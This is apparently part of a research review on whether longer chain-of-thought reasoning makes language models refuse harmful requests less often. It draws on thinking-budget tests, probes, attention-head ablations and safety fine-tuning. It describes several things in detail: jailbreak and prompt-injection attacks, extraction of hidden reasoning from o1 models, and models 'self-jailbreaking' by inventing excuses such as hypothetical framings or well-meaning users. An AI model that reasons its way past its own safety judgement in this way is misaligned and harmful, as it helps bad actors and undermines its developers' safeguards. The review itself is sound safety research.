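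The results may differ from those on SORRY-Bench because the prompts differ. A model can recognize a plain request for malware immediately. When the request is inside a story or role-play, recognizing it may take more reasoning, and that reasoning could lead the model to comply. Alternatively, most of the change may occur in the first 100 tokens of the trace, before Wu and colleagues began measuring.

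### An early change or a steady loss?

Suppose that every additional token carries the same small probability *p* of turning a refusal into compliance, and that nothing turns compliance back into refusal. Starting from the refusal rate at 100 tokens, the rate at a larger budget *B* would be

$$R(B) = R(100) \times (1-p)^{B-100}$$

Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the SORRY-Bench requests at 100 tokens. If *p*, the chance per token that a refusing trace turns to compliance, were one in 10,000, the model would refuse only about 14% at 16,000 tokens. Even if *p* were one in 100,000, the rate would fall to about 60%, a large enough drop for Wu and colleagues to have noticed. The measured rate stayed roughly flat, which almost rules out a steady one-way loss for this model on these requests. The rate could still stay flat if about as many traces turned back to refusal as turned away from it.

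Most open models refuse less with thinking on than with an empty thinking block. If refusals are flat from 100 tokens onwards, that drop must happen within the first 100 tokens, which suggests that thinking affects refusals mainly at the start. The argument is loose, however, because the on/off comparisons used different requests and judges from the thinking-budget tests.

It is also hard to reconcile with the LessThink results, where a single sentence of thinking barely reduced the larger DeepSeek models' safety on StrongReject, while full traces reduced it a great deal. For plain requests, the decisive part of the trace would have to be longer than one sentence but shorter than about 100 tokens, unless the loss on StrongReject reflects harmful traces more than harmful answers.

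The researchers behind *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* looked at the early part of the trace more directly. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut, they generated eight final responses and counted the share *q* that were refusals. They then measured disagreement as

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. Seven against one gives 0.44, and tossing a coin for each response would give 0.875 on average. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further with longer cuts. By that point, then, repeated attempts nearly always end the same way.

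The researchers take this to mean that the later thinking mostly completes what the opening started, but the measure doesn't quite establish that. The responses appear to follow directly from the shortened trace, so they show what the model would do if it stopped thinking there. A trace that led to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight harmful answers at full length would score 0 both times, even though the outcome had reversed. The trend towards compliance in three of the models also suggests that some prompts switch from refusal to compliance as the budget grows.

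One result, however, shows refusals clearly falling as reasoning grows longer. In a pilot experiment for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 HarmBench requests with minimal reasoning, 51% with natural reasoning and 80% with extended reasoning. Each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance can't explain increases of 24 and 29 points. Compliance rose slightly more from natural to extended reasoning than from minimal to natural, so the first stretch of thinking didn't cause the whole increase.

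Wu and colleagues didn't test any s1 models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. s1-32B is also unusual in that it learned to reason from 1,000 exam problems, whose traces would have taught it how to find solutions but not when to decline. Thinking longer may give such a model more chances to treat a request as a problem to solve. If so, the effect of a larger budget should depend on whether a model has learned to consider safety in its trace.

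### Does safety training decide the direction?

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* gives some support to this idea. The researchers further trained L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on SafeChain's safety prompts, with random target lengths of up to 4,000 tokens. Llama Guard 3 supplied the safety part of the reward.

They then gave the models 60 StrongReject requests at target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The share of safe responses rose with the target length, even after they stored the weights at lower precision to save computation. The least precise version was much less safe overall. At 512 tokens, it gave safe responses to 10% of the requests, compared with 40% at full precision.

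This test is small, so a rate of 40% over its 60 requests has a standard error of about 6 points. The lengths are targets that L1 models follow only loosely outside mathematics, although traces should still get longer from one setting to the next. Even so, the trend is the opposite of the one in the s1-32B pilot, and the training differs in the way the hypothesis requires.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models offer another test, because users can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used inputs in which no single part states the harmful aim in full, so a model has to infer it. The table shows the percentage of responses they counted as safe.

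| Model | Input length | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Short | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16,000 tokens | 7 | 60 | 76 |

More reasoning effort made both models safer, sometimes by more than 50 points. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average trace had 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high, or about 80, 500 and 1,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. So most of the change again came within the first few hundred tokens, but here it was toward safety.

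The study counts a response as unsafe only if the judge gives it 5 out of 5 for carrying out the harmful aim, so even a partly helpful answer counts as safe. Fu and colleagues point out that, besides reasoning length, the effort setting may affect a model's style, its tendency to correct itself and how readily it applies its safety policy. Budget forcing at 80 and 1,000 tokens might give different results.

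Their analysis of the traces suggests why effort helped. GPT-OSS-20B failed to recognise the aim as harmful in 72.7% of its responses at low effort, but in only 13.0% at high effort. The model needed some reasoning to work out the input's aim before it could refuse on grounds of harm. A plain request for a phishing email doesn't require that reasoning. When the input stated the harmful aim outright, both GPT-OSS models gave safe responses at least 98% of the time, so extra thinking could improve the result very little.

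This suggests that the effect of more thinking depends on the task as well as on safety training. More thinking may make a model safer when it still has something to work out, such as a hidden aim or how to apply a rule in the prompt, as in the injection tests. When a request is plainly harmful and the prompt contains no rule, the model has little left to discover after the first few sentences of its reasoning, and the refusal rate stays flat.

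The STAR-1 models fit this explanation better than the simpler one. They were trained on examples of reasoning about safety, so if such training determined whether refusals rise or fall with the budget, theirs should have risen. But Wu and colleagues report only minor fluctuations on SORRY-Bench across the models they tested. However, the STAR-1 models may have refused so many requests at 100 tokens that they had little room to improve, and the L1 models did improve on StrongReject, where the requests are also plainly harmful.

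Even where refusals rise with the thinking budget, the model may not be judging requests any better. Longer thinking also made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless prompts, so some of its improvement at higher effort could come from being more willing to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

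## Why do harmful answers tend to follow longer reasoning?

When a reasoning model determines when to stop thinking, its harmful answers tend to follow longer traces than its refusals do. This could happen even if length had no effect on refusal, because a model that is going to answer also has to plan its answer. The available evidence fits this explanation well for many models, though in some of them longer reasoning may also cause part of the harm.

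Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, found that harmful answers had longer thinking than harmless ones in all three groups of models tested: four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and commercial models from the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek families. The requests came from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar set of 520 harmful instructions, and each included a jailbreak attack. A response counted as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful. Among 1,440 hand-labelled responses, almost all of those that this rule marked as harmful were harmful.

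The plots alone don't show how strong the relationship is, and Yang gives no correlation coefficient or average lengths. The plots also pool responses to different requests and attacks. With thinking on, the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B on between 2.1% and 40.2% of the AdvBench requests, depending on the attack. If the more successful attacks also required more reasoning to process, length and harm would rise together for that reason alone.

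### Refusing takes less planning

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60 after 200 tokens of reasoning and answers 40 after 900 tokens. In each case, the opening of the trace determines whether the model refuses, and the model uses the rest of a long trace only to work out the answer.

Length predicts harm perfectly here, since the harmful answers are exactly those with traces over 500 tokens. Capping the reasoning at 500 tokens still wouldn't remove them, because the model would answer the same 40 of the 100 requests, perhaps with less polish. Forcing it to write 900 tokens before each refusal wouldn't change the other 60 either, so the harmful compliance rate is 40% at every thinking budget.

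Data from *ThinkSafe* (2026) suggest that longer responses are linked to answering rather than to harm. The researchers had Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled models write their own safety training data, keeping refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. In both families, the responses to harmless prompts were consistently longer. All the responses are meant to be safe, so harmful content can't explain the extra length. The comparison is loose, though, because the lengths cover whole responses, not just the reasoning, and the method steers models towards refusing harmful prompts, which may shorten those responses.

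The extra planning also complicates a finding in *RAPO* (2026), which measured the share of each trace that dealt with safety. The share was significantly higher in refusals than in successful attacks, which the paper takes as support for the view that deeper safety reasoning makes models more robust. But suppose every trace in the invented example contains 150 tokens about safety. That is 75% of a 200-token refusal and 17% of a 900-token answer. The share differs more than fourfold although the amount of safety reasoning is the same, so the number of safety tokens would be a better measure of depth.

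*RAPO* also argues that more complex prompts require more safety reasoning. If complex requests take longer to think through and are also harder to recognise as harmful, complexity could produce a correlation between longer reasoning and harmful answers, in addition to any effect of planning.

### Does the outcome come before the length?

The invented example assumes that the opening of the trace settles the outcome. To test how early a refusal can be predicted, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its trace. Given one prompt the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only that token itself did little better than chance in most of the models. The trace is only one token long at that point,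 so its length can't have produced the signal.

This doesn't prove that the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer. The classifier compares different prompts, so it may partly detect how alarming a request looks. An outcome can also be predictable and still depend on the later reasoning, if that reasoning reliably leads the model to answer a certain kind of request.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* avoids the first problem by holding the prompt fixed. The researchers sampled five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.212 among all answers to the same prompt and 0.108 among answers that followed the same trace. Much of the variation therefore depends on which trace the model writes. For one request about identity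 theft, three traces always led to refusal and the other two always led to full compliance.

The researchers then gave the model just the first sentence of a trace and let it write the rest, 15 times per sentence. The average score was 0.00 when the sentence described someone asking the model how to commit identity theft, and 0.98 when it described the model trying to figure out how someone might do it. The two sentences are almost the same length, so any difference in trace length would have arisen mostly after the opening had largely determined the outcome. However, this prompt was chosen because the trace mattered a great deal, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome took shape more gradually.

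Sampling one prompt repeatedly removes differences between requests, but comparing the lengths of the resulting traces still wouldn't show the effect of length. If the 100 traces in the invented example all came from one prompt, the harmful ones would still be longer, because planning an answer would still add to the trace.

To separate the two readings, a researcher could cut each 900-token trace at 200 tokens and have the model answer several times from there. If it nearly always complied, the remaining 700 tokens were probably planning. If it often refused at 200 tokens and complied at 900, the extra reasoning had changed the outcome. Cutting only the traces that ended in harm would be misleading because it could reveal only changes towards compliance. The traces that ended in refusal need the same test, with their reasoning forced to continue to 900 tokens.

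The effect of forcing a thinking budget varies by model. Where refusal rates stayed roughly flat, as in the test on twelve open models, planning or differences between requests could explain most of the correlation between longer reasoning and harmful answers. But larger budgets raised compliance in s1-32B and, on harder prompts, in three of the four models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, so some of the correlation in those models is probably causal.

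### When harm counts in the trace

Some studies score the trace itself, and then part of the link with length follows from the way they count. Wu and colleagues, the team behind the budget test on twelve models, set out the reasoning formally. Suppose that each token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a given token is harmless is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *L* tokens are harmless is at most (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *L* times. So

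$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful token in } L \text{ tokens}) \geq 1-(1-p)^L$$

A small risk at each step adds up over a long trace. If *p* is 0.0001, the bound is about 1% at 100 tokens, 10% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

By definition, the probability that a trace contains at least one harmful token can't fall as *L* grows, even if *p* varies, because a harmful token among the first 100 is still in the trace at 16,000. But a model whose reasoning was heading towards compliance can still refuse in its final answer. Refusals don't have to decline as traces get longer, so a steady one-way decline would be a finding about the model.

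The same formula applies if *p* is the chance that a token begins an objection to the request, so longer traces are also more likely to contain an objection. The bound alone doesn't show whether the harmful material or the objection will determine the answer.

This accumulation may also partly explain another of Yang's findings. About 80% of the harmful responses contained a phrase from a list of refusal strings, from which Yang concludes that the models answered despite knowing that the request was harmful. But the list includes "never", "cannot" and "is not", and a long response on almost any subject is likely to contain one of them. Length may also have raised the harmfulness scores. The instructions to the judging models include a sample response with its reasoning trace, so the judges probably received the traces too, and a longer trace has more text that they could rate as harmful.

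### What a constant risk leaves out

The bound is correct as long as *p* is the lowest risk at any point in the trace, but in a real trace that minimum may be close to zero. Once a model has decided to refuse a request for a phishing email, it may spend the next 500 tokens on how to word the refusal, with almost no chance of writing anything harmful. For a model that is drafting the email, nearly every sentence may be harmful. Using the average risk as *p* hides this variation and can give the wrong answer.

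Suppose that half of the requests carry a risk of 0.0002 per token and the other half carry none. The average is still 0.0001, but at 16,000 tokens only 48% of the traces would contain a harmful token, compared with 80% if every request carried the average risk. The share could never pass 50%, however long the traces became. A model that firmly refuses some requests could therefore produce traces of any length for them without writing harmful text.

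A single token also probably cannot be harmful in the relevant sense. The word "bomb", for example, can appear in a refusal as easily as in bomb-making instructions. A password can leak in a few tokens, but usable instructions for a weapon take many connected sentences.

### Harmful traces behind stable answers

When Wu and colleagues scored the traces from their SORRY-Bench test, safety fell by 20 to 40 points as the thinking budget grew, even though refusals in the final answers stayed roughly level. The definition explains why the trace scores would tend to fall but not why they fell so far, so the result shows that longer traces contained substantially more unsafe material. Part of the fall may come from how short the traces were at the smallest budgets. A trace of 100 tokens has room for little more than restating the request, so it can look safe simply because the model hasn't started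 planning.

Scores for final answers and traces can move in opposite directions. With injected instructions, larger budgets generally made final answers more resistant, but the share of safe traces from DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. When the planted question asks what a book is made of, a model might write "paper" in its trace, note that it should ignore the question, and then leave it out of its response. Depending on how the scoring treats such a mention, that trace could count as a failure even though the response to the user is correct.

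The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study that found traces to be less safe than final answers and identified unsafe thoughts as the main cause of unsafe responses. The causal claim calls for the same caution as the correlation with length. A model that plans a harmful answer in its trace will produce an unsafe trace followed by an unsafe answer, whether the planning changed the outcome or only carried out one that was already settled.

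How much a harmful trace matters depends on who can read it and what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues consider it less of a concern for injected instructions, because the attacker normally wants to change the final output. A secret that appears in a visible trace has leaked, even if the answer leaves it out. Harmful requests can be just as serious, because someone who wants bomb instructions can copy them from the trace even if the answer refuses. Open models show their traces to whoever runs them, so a low harmful compliance rate based only on their answers can understate the danger.

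Hiding the trace reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a red-teaming competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A trace can also cause harm even if nobody reads it. Some models call external tools while they reason, and an unsafe call can delete a file or send an email before the model writes its answer, when a refusal is too late to undo it. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls within their traces, and by planting instructions meant to trigger them. Phi-4-Reasoning resisted every attempt with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000.

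## What happens inside the reasoning that turns a refusal into compliance?

Researchers have looked for the cause in both the text of the trace and the model's internal computation. Some find that models reason their way into giving harmful answers, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. Others find that the outcome can largely be predicted before the reasoning begins, that the inclination to refuse disappears just as the thinking ends, or that training on maths disturbs neurons that refusals depend on. Self-jailbreaking gives the clearest reason to expect more harm from longer thinking, but Yong and Bach tested only one length. The other explanations mostly predict that the content of a trace, or the presence of one, matters more than its length.

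### Talking itself into an answer

A reasoning trace contains self-jailbreaking if the model uses it to justify a request that it has recognised as harmful. For instance, when a user asks how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the model may assume that the user is a security professional testing defences. In other traces, the model assumes that the question is hypothetical or for a story, or that the law might allow an exception. Nothing in the prompt suggests these assumptions, and they don't seem to come from the training data either, since Yong and Bach didn't find frequent phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in the examples used to train s1.1.

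GPT-5 labelled the traces, and the researchers checked its labels by annotating 250 traces (nearly 8,300 sentences) by hand. GPT-5 found 93.0% of the traces that contained self-jailbreaking, and 93.9% of the traces it flagged did contain it. Across the nine reasoning models, 20% to 60% of harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. Yong and Bach acknowledge that self-jailbreaking leaves a large share of harmful answers unexplained.

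In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model also reasoned correctly that the request was harmful. The instructions to GPT-5 partly guarantee this, because they define self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. In a separate test that avoids this circularity, Yong and Bach asked the models outright whether each StrongReject request was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. However, all the requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would do just as well. A model that recognises harm when asked also may not weigh it unprompted. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning training simply erased the models' knowledge of what is harmful.

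To see what the sentences do, Yong and Bach measured the model's internal state, the list of numbers each layer uses to represent the text so far. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was trained, 100 questions from XSTest with five pairs of opposing instructions, such as always to help and always to decline. The difference between its internal states in the two sets of responses gives a "compliance" direction. They derived a direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, using instructions to classify requests as unsafe or safe. The two directions are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical. Projecting a new state onto either direction gives a score for how strongly it expresses compliance or perceived harm.

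Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, the researchers kept everything before it and had s1.1-7B regenerate the sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. In 102 hand-annotated cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by only 0.1. Sentences that supposed a hypothetical situation raised compliance the most, by 4.4, while those that assumed a well-meaning user lowered perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1.

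Because both versions follow the same prompt and the same earlier reasoning, this is good evidence that the sentences cause the internal shift. It doesn't show that the shift causes the harmful answer, because the scores don't measure how often the model refused after a replacement. A more direct test would be to let the model finish the trace from both versions and count the refusals. Yong and Bach did show that the internal state can control refusals. When they pushed it towards greater perceived harmfulness right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. But a strong enough push might produce a refusal even if something other than the shift had led the model to comply.

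The sentences also got past the safety training of the original Qwen model and a model from another family when Yong and Bach added them to StrongReject requests. But they don't always work on the model that writes them. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with some safety examples, about 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace with self-jailbreaking. The range for harmful answers in the original models was 20% to 60%, so such a sentence doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Its effect probably depends on how ready the model already was to comply.

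More thinking would give a model more chances to write a self-jailbreaking sentence. The annotated traces average about 33 sentences. If each sentence had a 3% chance of being self-jailbreaking, 63% of traces that long would contain at least one, compared with 87% of traces twice as long. But longer traces would also have more room for objections, and Yong and Bach didn't vary the thinking budget, so their data can't show which effect would be larger. They suggest that self-jailbreaking explains why models become safer with thinking suppressed, since a model that doesn't think can't reason its way into complying. This probably explains only part of the gain in safety, because many harmful answers follow traces without self-jailbreaking.

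### An outcome visible at the first token

Part of the change that fine-tuning makes to s1.1-7B is present before the model starts reasoning. At the last token of a StrongReject request, its compliance score is already strongly positive, while that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is strongly negative.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* argues more broadly that thinking in four other models mostly continues toward an outcome set at the start. Its main evidence is the classifier, or probe, that ranked pairs of refused and answered prompts correctly 84% to 95% of the time from the first token of the trace. The probe uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the model's internal state and converts the total into a probability of refusal.

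Predicting whether the model will refuse or comply with a single prompt is harder than ranking pairs, and the probe's balanced accuracy on this task was 76% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliances, so guessing would score 50%. The errors could come from reasoning that changed the outcome, from chance in sampling the response, or from an imperfect probe. The signal also appears before the first token of the trace. Probes at 20 positions along the user's request found little signal in most of the request, then a sharp rise near the end.

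The test with shortened traces also suggests that the outcome is decided early. Continuation variance, which measures disagreement among eight answers, averaged below 0.2 after only 20% of the trace. But an average of 0.2 could mean that the answers split six to two for 27% of the shortened traces (a variance of 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75) and were unanimous for the rest. The outcome could therefore still be undecided in a sizeable minority of cases.

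Continuation variance can also miss a later reversal, so testing individual sentences is more informative. Three language models labelled the sentences in traces for 500 prompts as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Depending on the model, 15% to 34% of traces switched sides at least once. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the answers, and about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

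Many self-jailbreaking sentences would count as such switches, from an objection to an excuse. The test suggests that most of these sentences have little effect on the answers of the four models tested. It didn't cover s1.1, whose excuses may affect its answers more. Qwen3-8B still averaged 0.10 significant switches per trace, and across the models 87% to 98% of significant switches moved the answers in the direction the wording implied. The test can't detect a gradual drift in which no single switch makes a significant difference.

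If the outcome is nearly fixed a fifth of the way through, the rest of the trace should make little difference. That fits the finding that refusals stay flat past the natural stopping point better than the finding that compliance rises before it. But a fifth of a 5,000-token trace is 1,000 tokens, so a short thinking budget could still cut off reasoning that matters.

### A drop at the end of thinking

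Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the trace. They trained a probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary answers in UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and used it to score every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models, and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which are the fixed tokens that close the thinking block. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop.

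Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They interpret it to mean that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse for most of the trace, until something suppresses that intention at the end. But in the examples used to train the probe, the refusals concern harmful requests and the ordinary answers mostly don't, so the probe may partly detect that the text is about something harmful. In that case, the high scores in the middle of the trace would show that the model recognises the harm, as it does in many self-jailbreaking traces, but not that it is about to refuse.

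Measurements inside Qwen3-4B support this alternative. Yan and colleagues built one probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and another to distinguish refusal from compliance. With thinking on, the model's internal states clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but the scores for refusal and compliance overlapped within the trace. The researchers averaged the scores over many trace tokens, which may have hidden a difference at particular points.

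However, the cliff does seem to matter for behaviour. Yin and colleagues traced it to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They used the probe to score what each head added to the internal state at the point of the drop. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Without this change, DeepSeek's distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another set of direct harmful requests.

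Switching heads off can also damage a model, which may then produce fewer harmful answers simply because it writes less usable text. To limit this, the team kept the size of the heads' output stable, and they avoided removing 10% of the heads when generating answers because the text might break down. They also note that the remaining parts of a network can compensate for missing ones and the same activations serve several tasks. So the experiment supports a causal role for the heads, but it doesn't show that their only function is to suppress refusals.

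Long and short traces end with the same few tokens, so a drop confined to those tokens needn't grow with length. But the attention heads involved draw on earlier text. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking progressively shorter and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. This is one of the few mechanistic results in which the amount of thinking varied, and it suggests that length has an effect. However, cutting a trace also removes its later content, such as a plan for the answer, which could explain the result instead.

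### Can the outcome be settled early and the refusal lost late?

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, refused and answered prompts are already easy to tell apart at the first token, yet the refusal score falls at the end of the thinking. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested the same model and found that the opening sentence of the trace can determine whether the model refuses.

The opening of the trace may influence the outcome, and the last few tokens may carry it out. Suppose the model begins by treating a request for help with identity theft as a problem to solve. The trace continues that way, perhaps while noting that identity theft is illegal, which keeps Yin's refusal score high. When the thinking ends, the attention heads retrieve information for the answer from a trace that contains a plan rather than a decision to decline, and the score drops. If the model had opened by describing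 a user asking about a crime, the trace would have contained a decision to decline.

This would also account for a pattern that *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* calls the refusal valley. The researchers measured how far apart the internal states of refused and answered prompts are at each point *t* in the trace:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V(t)}$$

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average states for refusals and compliances, and *V* is the variation within the two groups. The ratio is high at the first token, falls in the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. If the model recognises harm in both groups while it thinks, the two groups' states should be harder to tell apart in the middle. They should separate again once the model turns to its answer, which is a refusal in one group and a set of instructions in the other.

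The valley could also come from differences in topic between traces. All traces begin and end in much the same way, but in the middle one may be about credit cards and another about chemicals, which increases *V*. If *V* quadruples while the averages for refusal and compliance stay equally far apart, *J* falls by three quarters.

Sentence-by-sentence resampling suggests that the opening of the trace influences the outcome. For 32 prompts, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* had the Llama model continue 10 times from the prompt alone, then from the prompt and one sentence of the trace, then from two, and so on. The outcomes varied widely at first, but much less after the first few sentences. The opening also affected compliance in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average compliance score was 0.13 with the opening in which someone asks how to commit identity theft, and 1.00 with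 the one in which the model tries to figure out how someone might do it.

These prompts aren't typical, because the researchers picked ones where different traces led to different outcomes but the answers to any one trace nearly always agreed. This excludes prompts whose outcome was still open when the thinking ended, where a late drop would be most likely to decide it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome also settled more gradually over the trace, so the account may apply mainly to distilled models.

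Yan and colleagues started the thinking of eight models with a general-purpose statement that the model would follow an effort-minimizing pattern, for instance by seeking "simple confirmation" instead of re-examining its reasoning. Harmful answers were about 10% more common on average than with openings that told the models to avoid the pattern. Some of that gap may come from the comparison openings making the models more careful.

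If the opening of the trace determines whether the model will refuse and the closing tokens carry that out, extra thinking in between should matter only when it changes what the heads attend to at the end. Refusals would then stay roughly flat over a wide range of budgets, as they did in the test on twelve open models. A good check would be to predict the size of the drop from the model's state at the first token of the trace. If the prediction worked well, the drop would probably be a consequence of the early outcome. If the drop varied greatly among prompts whose starting states looked the same, something later in the trace would be causing it.

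### Attention to an empty thinking block

Yan and colleagues found other attention heads that support refusals. In Qwen3-4B, they looked for heads that attend strongly to the empty thinking block when thinking is off. One, in the tenth layer, attends to the word "assistant" at the start of the model's turn when thinking is on, but to the empty block when thinking is off. The most influential of these heads are in the lower layers, unlike the refusal-suppressing heads that Yin and colleagues found in the deeper layers of other models.

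With thinking off, removing these heads weakened the refusal signal at the empty block more than removing random heads did. This is evidence that they help maintain the signal. But the effect was measured as a probe score, which doesn't show how many harmful requests the model would go on to answer. The difference in attention is also partly due to format, since the model can only attend to an empty block when there is one.

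Yan and colleagues interpret the shift in attention as a way of limiting rationalisation. If they are right, filling the block should weaken refusals because it removes the empty space the heads rely on. A single sentence might then weaken refusals as effectively as 2,000 tokens. The LessThink results on StrongReject don't fit this well, since one sentence barely lowered the larger DeepSeek models' safety scores, but those models may not have such heads.

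After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, the heads still shifted their attention to the empty thinking block, but refusal and compliance were less separated there, so the heads had less of a signal to pick up. That would help to explain why an empty block recovered only about a third of the lost refusals in s1.1-32B.

### Neurons shared by maths and safety

To find out how fine-tuning damages refusals, Yan and colleagues looked for the neurons that support refusals. They reworded each HEx-PHI request as little as possible so that the model would clearly refuse it, then compared the activations for the two versions. They called a neuron "safety-critical" if it was much more active for the reworded version in every pair.

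Zeroing these neurons raised the harmful compliance rate by an average of 13.26 percentage points, while zeroing an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Maths accuracy fell by 18.19 points after zeroing the safety-critical neurons and by 7.32 after zeroing the random ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that maths and safety rely on some of the same neurons, so training on one can interfere with the other.

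General damage to the model can't easily explain the result, because such damage should make harmful answers worse and therefore rarer. But the fall in maths accuracy is weaker evidence of a special link between maths and safety, because the selected neurons may be important for many tasks. Removing them would then hurt maths more than removing random neurons. Testing an unrelated ability, such as translation, would show whether the overlap is specific to maths.

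The researchers also devised a measure of the conflict during training, called reciprocal activation shift. It combines δ_safe, the amount by which activations shrink on harmful requests, with δ_math, the amount by which they grow on maths problems:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both shifts are large. Shifts of 4 and 1 give 1.6, while two shifts of 2.5 give 2.5, although both pairs add up to 5. If maths training takes over neurons that supported refusals, the measure should rise along with the harmful compliance rate.

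Yan and colleagues tested this on eight checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from training on GSM8K. The table shows how strongly several measures correlate with the change in harmful compliance. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
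| Reciprocal activation shift | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Same measure, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Growth on maths only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on safety only | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

The new measure has the best average, but its results vary by model. With eight checkpoints, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Qwen3-4B is well above that threshold, OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B are borderline, and Phi3.5-Mini is well below it. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons do almost as well as the safety-critical ones, and KL divergence does better than either.

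Growth in maths activations alone predicts harmful compliance better than the combined measure in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, while shrinkage in safety activations alone barely predicts it on average. The correlation could therefore partly reflect training progress. If maths activations and harmful compliance both tend to rise with each pass over the data, they will correlate across checkpoints even if neither causes the other.

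Since this damage is in the weights, it would lower refusals at every thinking budget. Longer training traces could make it worse, because the extra training may push the shared neurons further. The content of the traces matters too. In Qwen3-4B, training on GSM8K traces without effort-minimizing patterns shrank activations on harmful requests 27.66% less than training on traces with them, though the two sets are similar in length. Measuring the shift in models trained on short and long traces would show whether length adds to it.

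## Do safety examples need long reasoning to restore refusals?

Developers can restore refusals by training a reasoning model on safety examples, which pair harmful requests with responses that decline. These responses usually include a reasoning trace. In the most direct comparison, responses of about 150 tokens restored refusals about as well as responses of about 400, but examples with no trace did much worse in three of the four models. Short traces therefore take less compute, but there's little evidence that they work better. Developers can also keep the long maths traces in the training data, since adding 50 safety examples to a thousand of them brought back most refusals.

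### Six kinds of safety example

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* combines 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 training prompts. The researchers produced responses in six ways:

- Default: DeepSeek-R1 answers without special instructions.
- RealSafe: R1 is told to look for legal and ethical risks as it thinks, and to refuse if they are clear.
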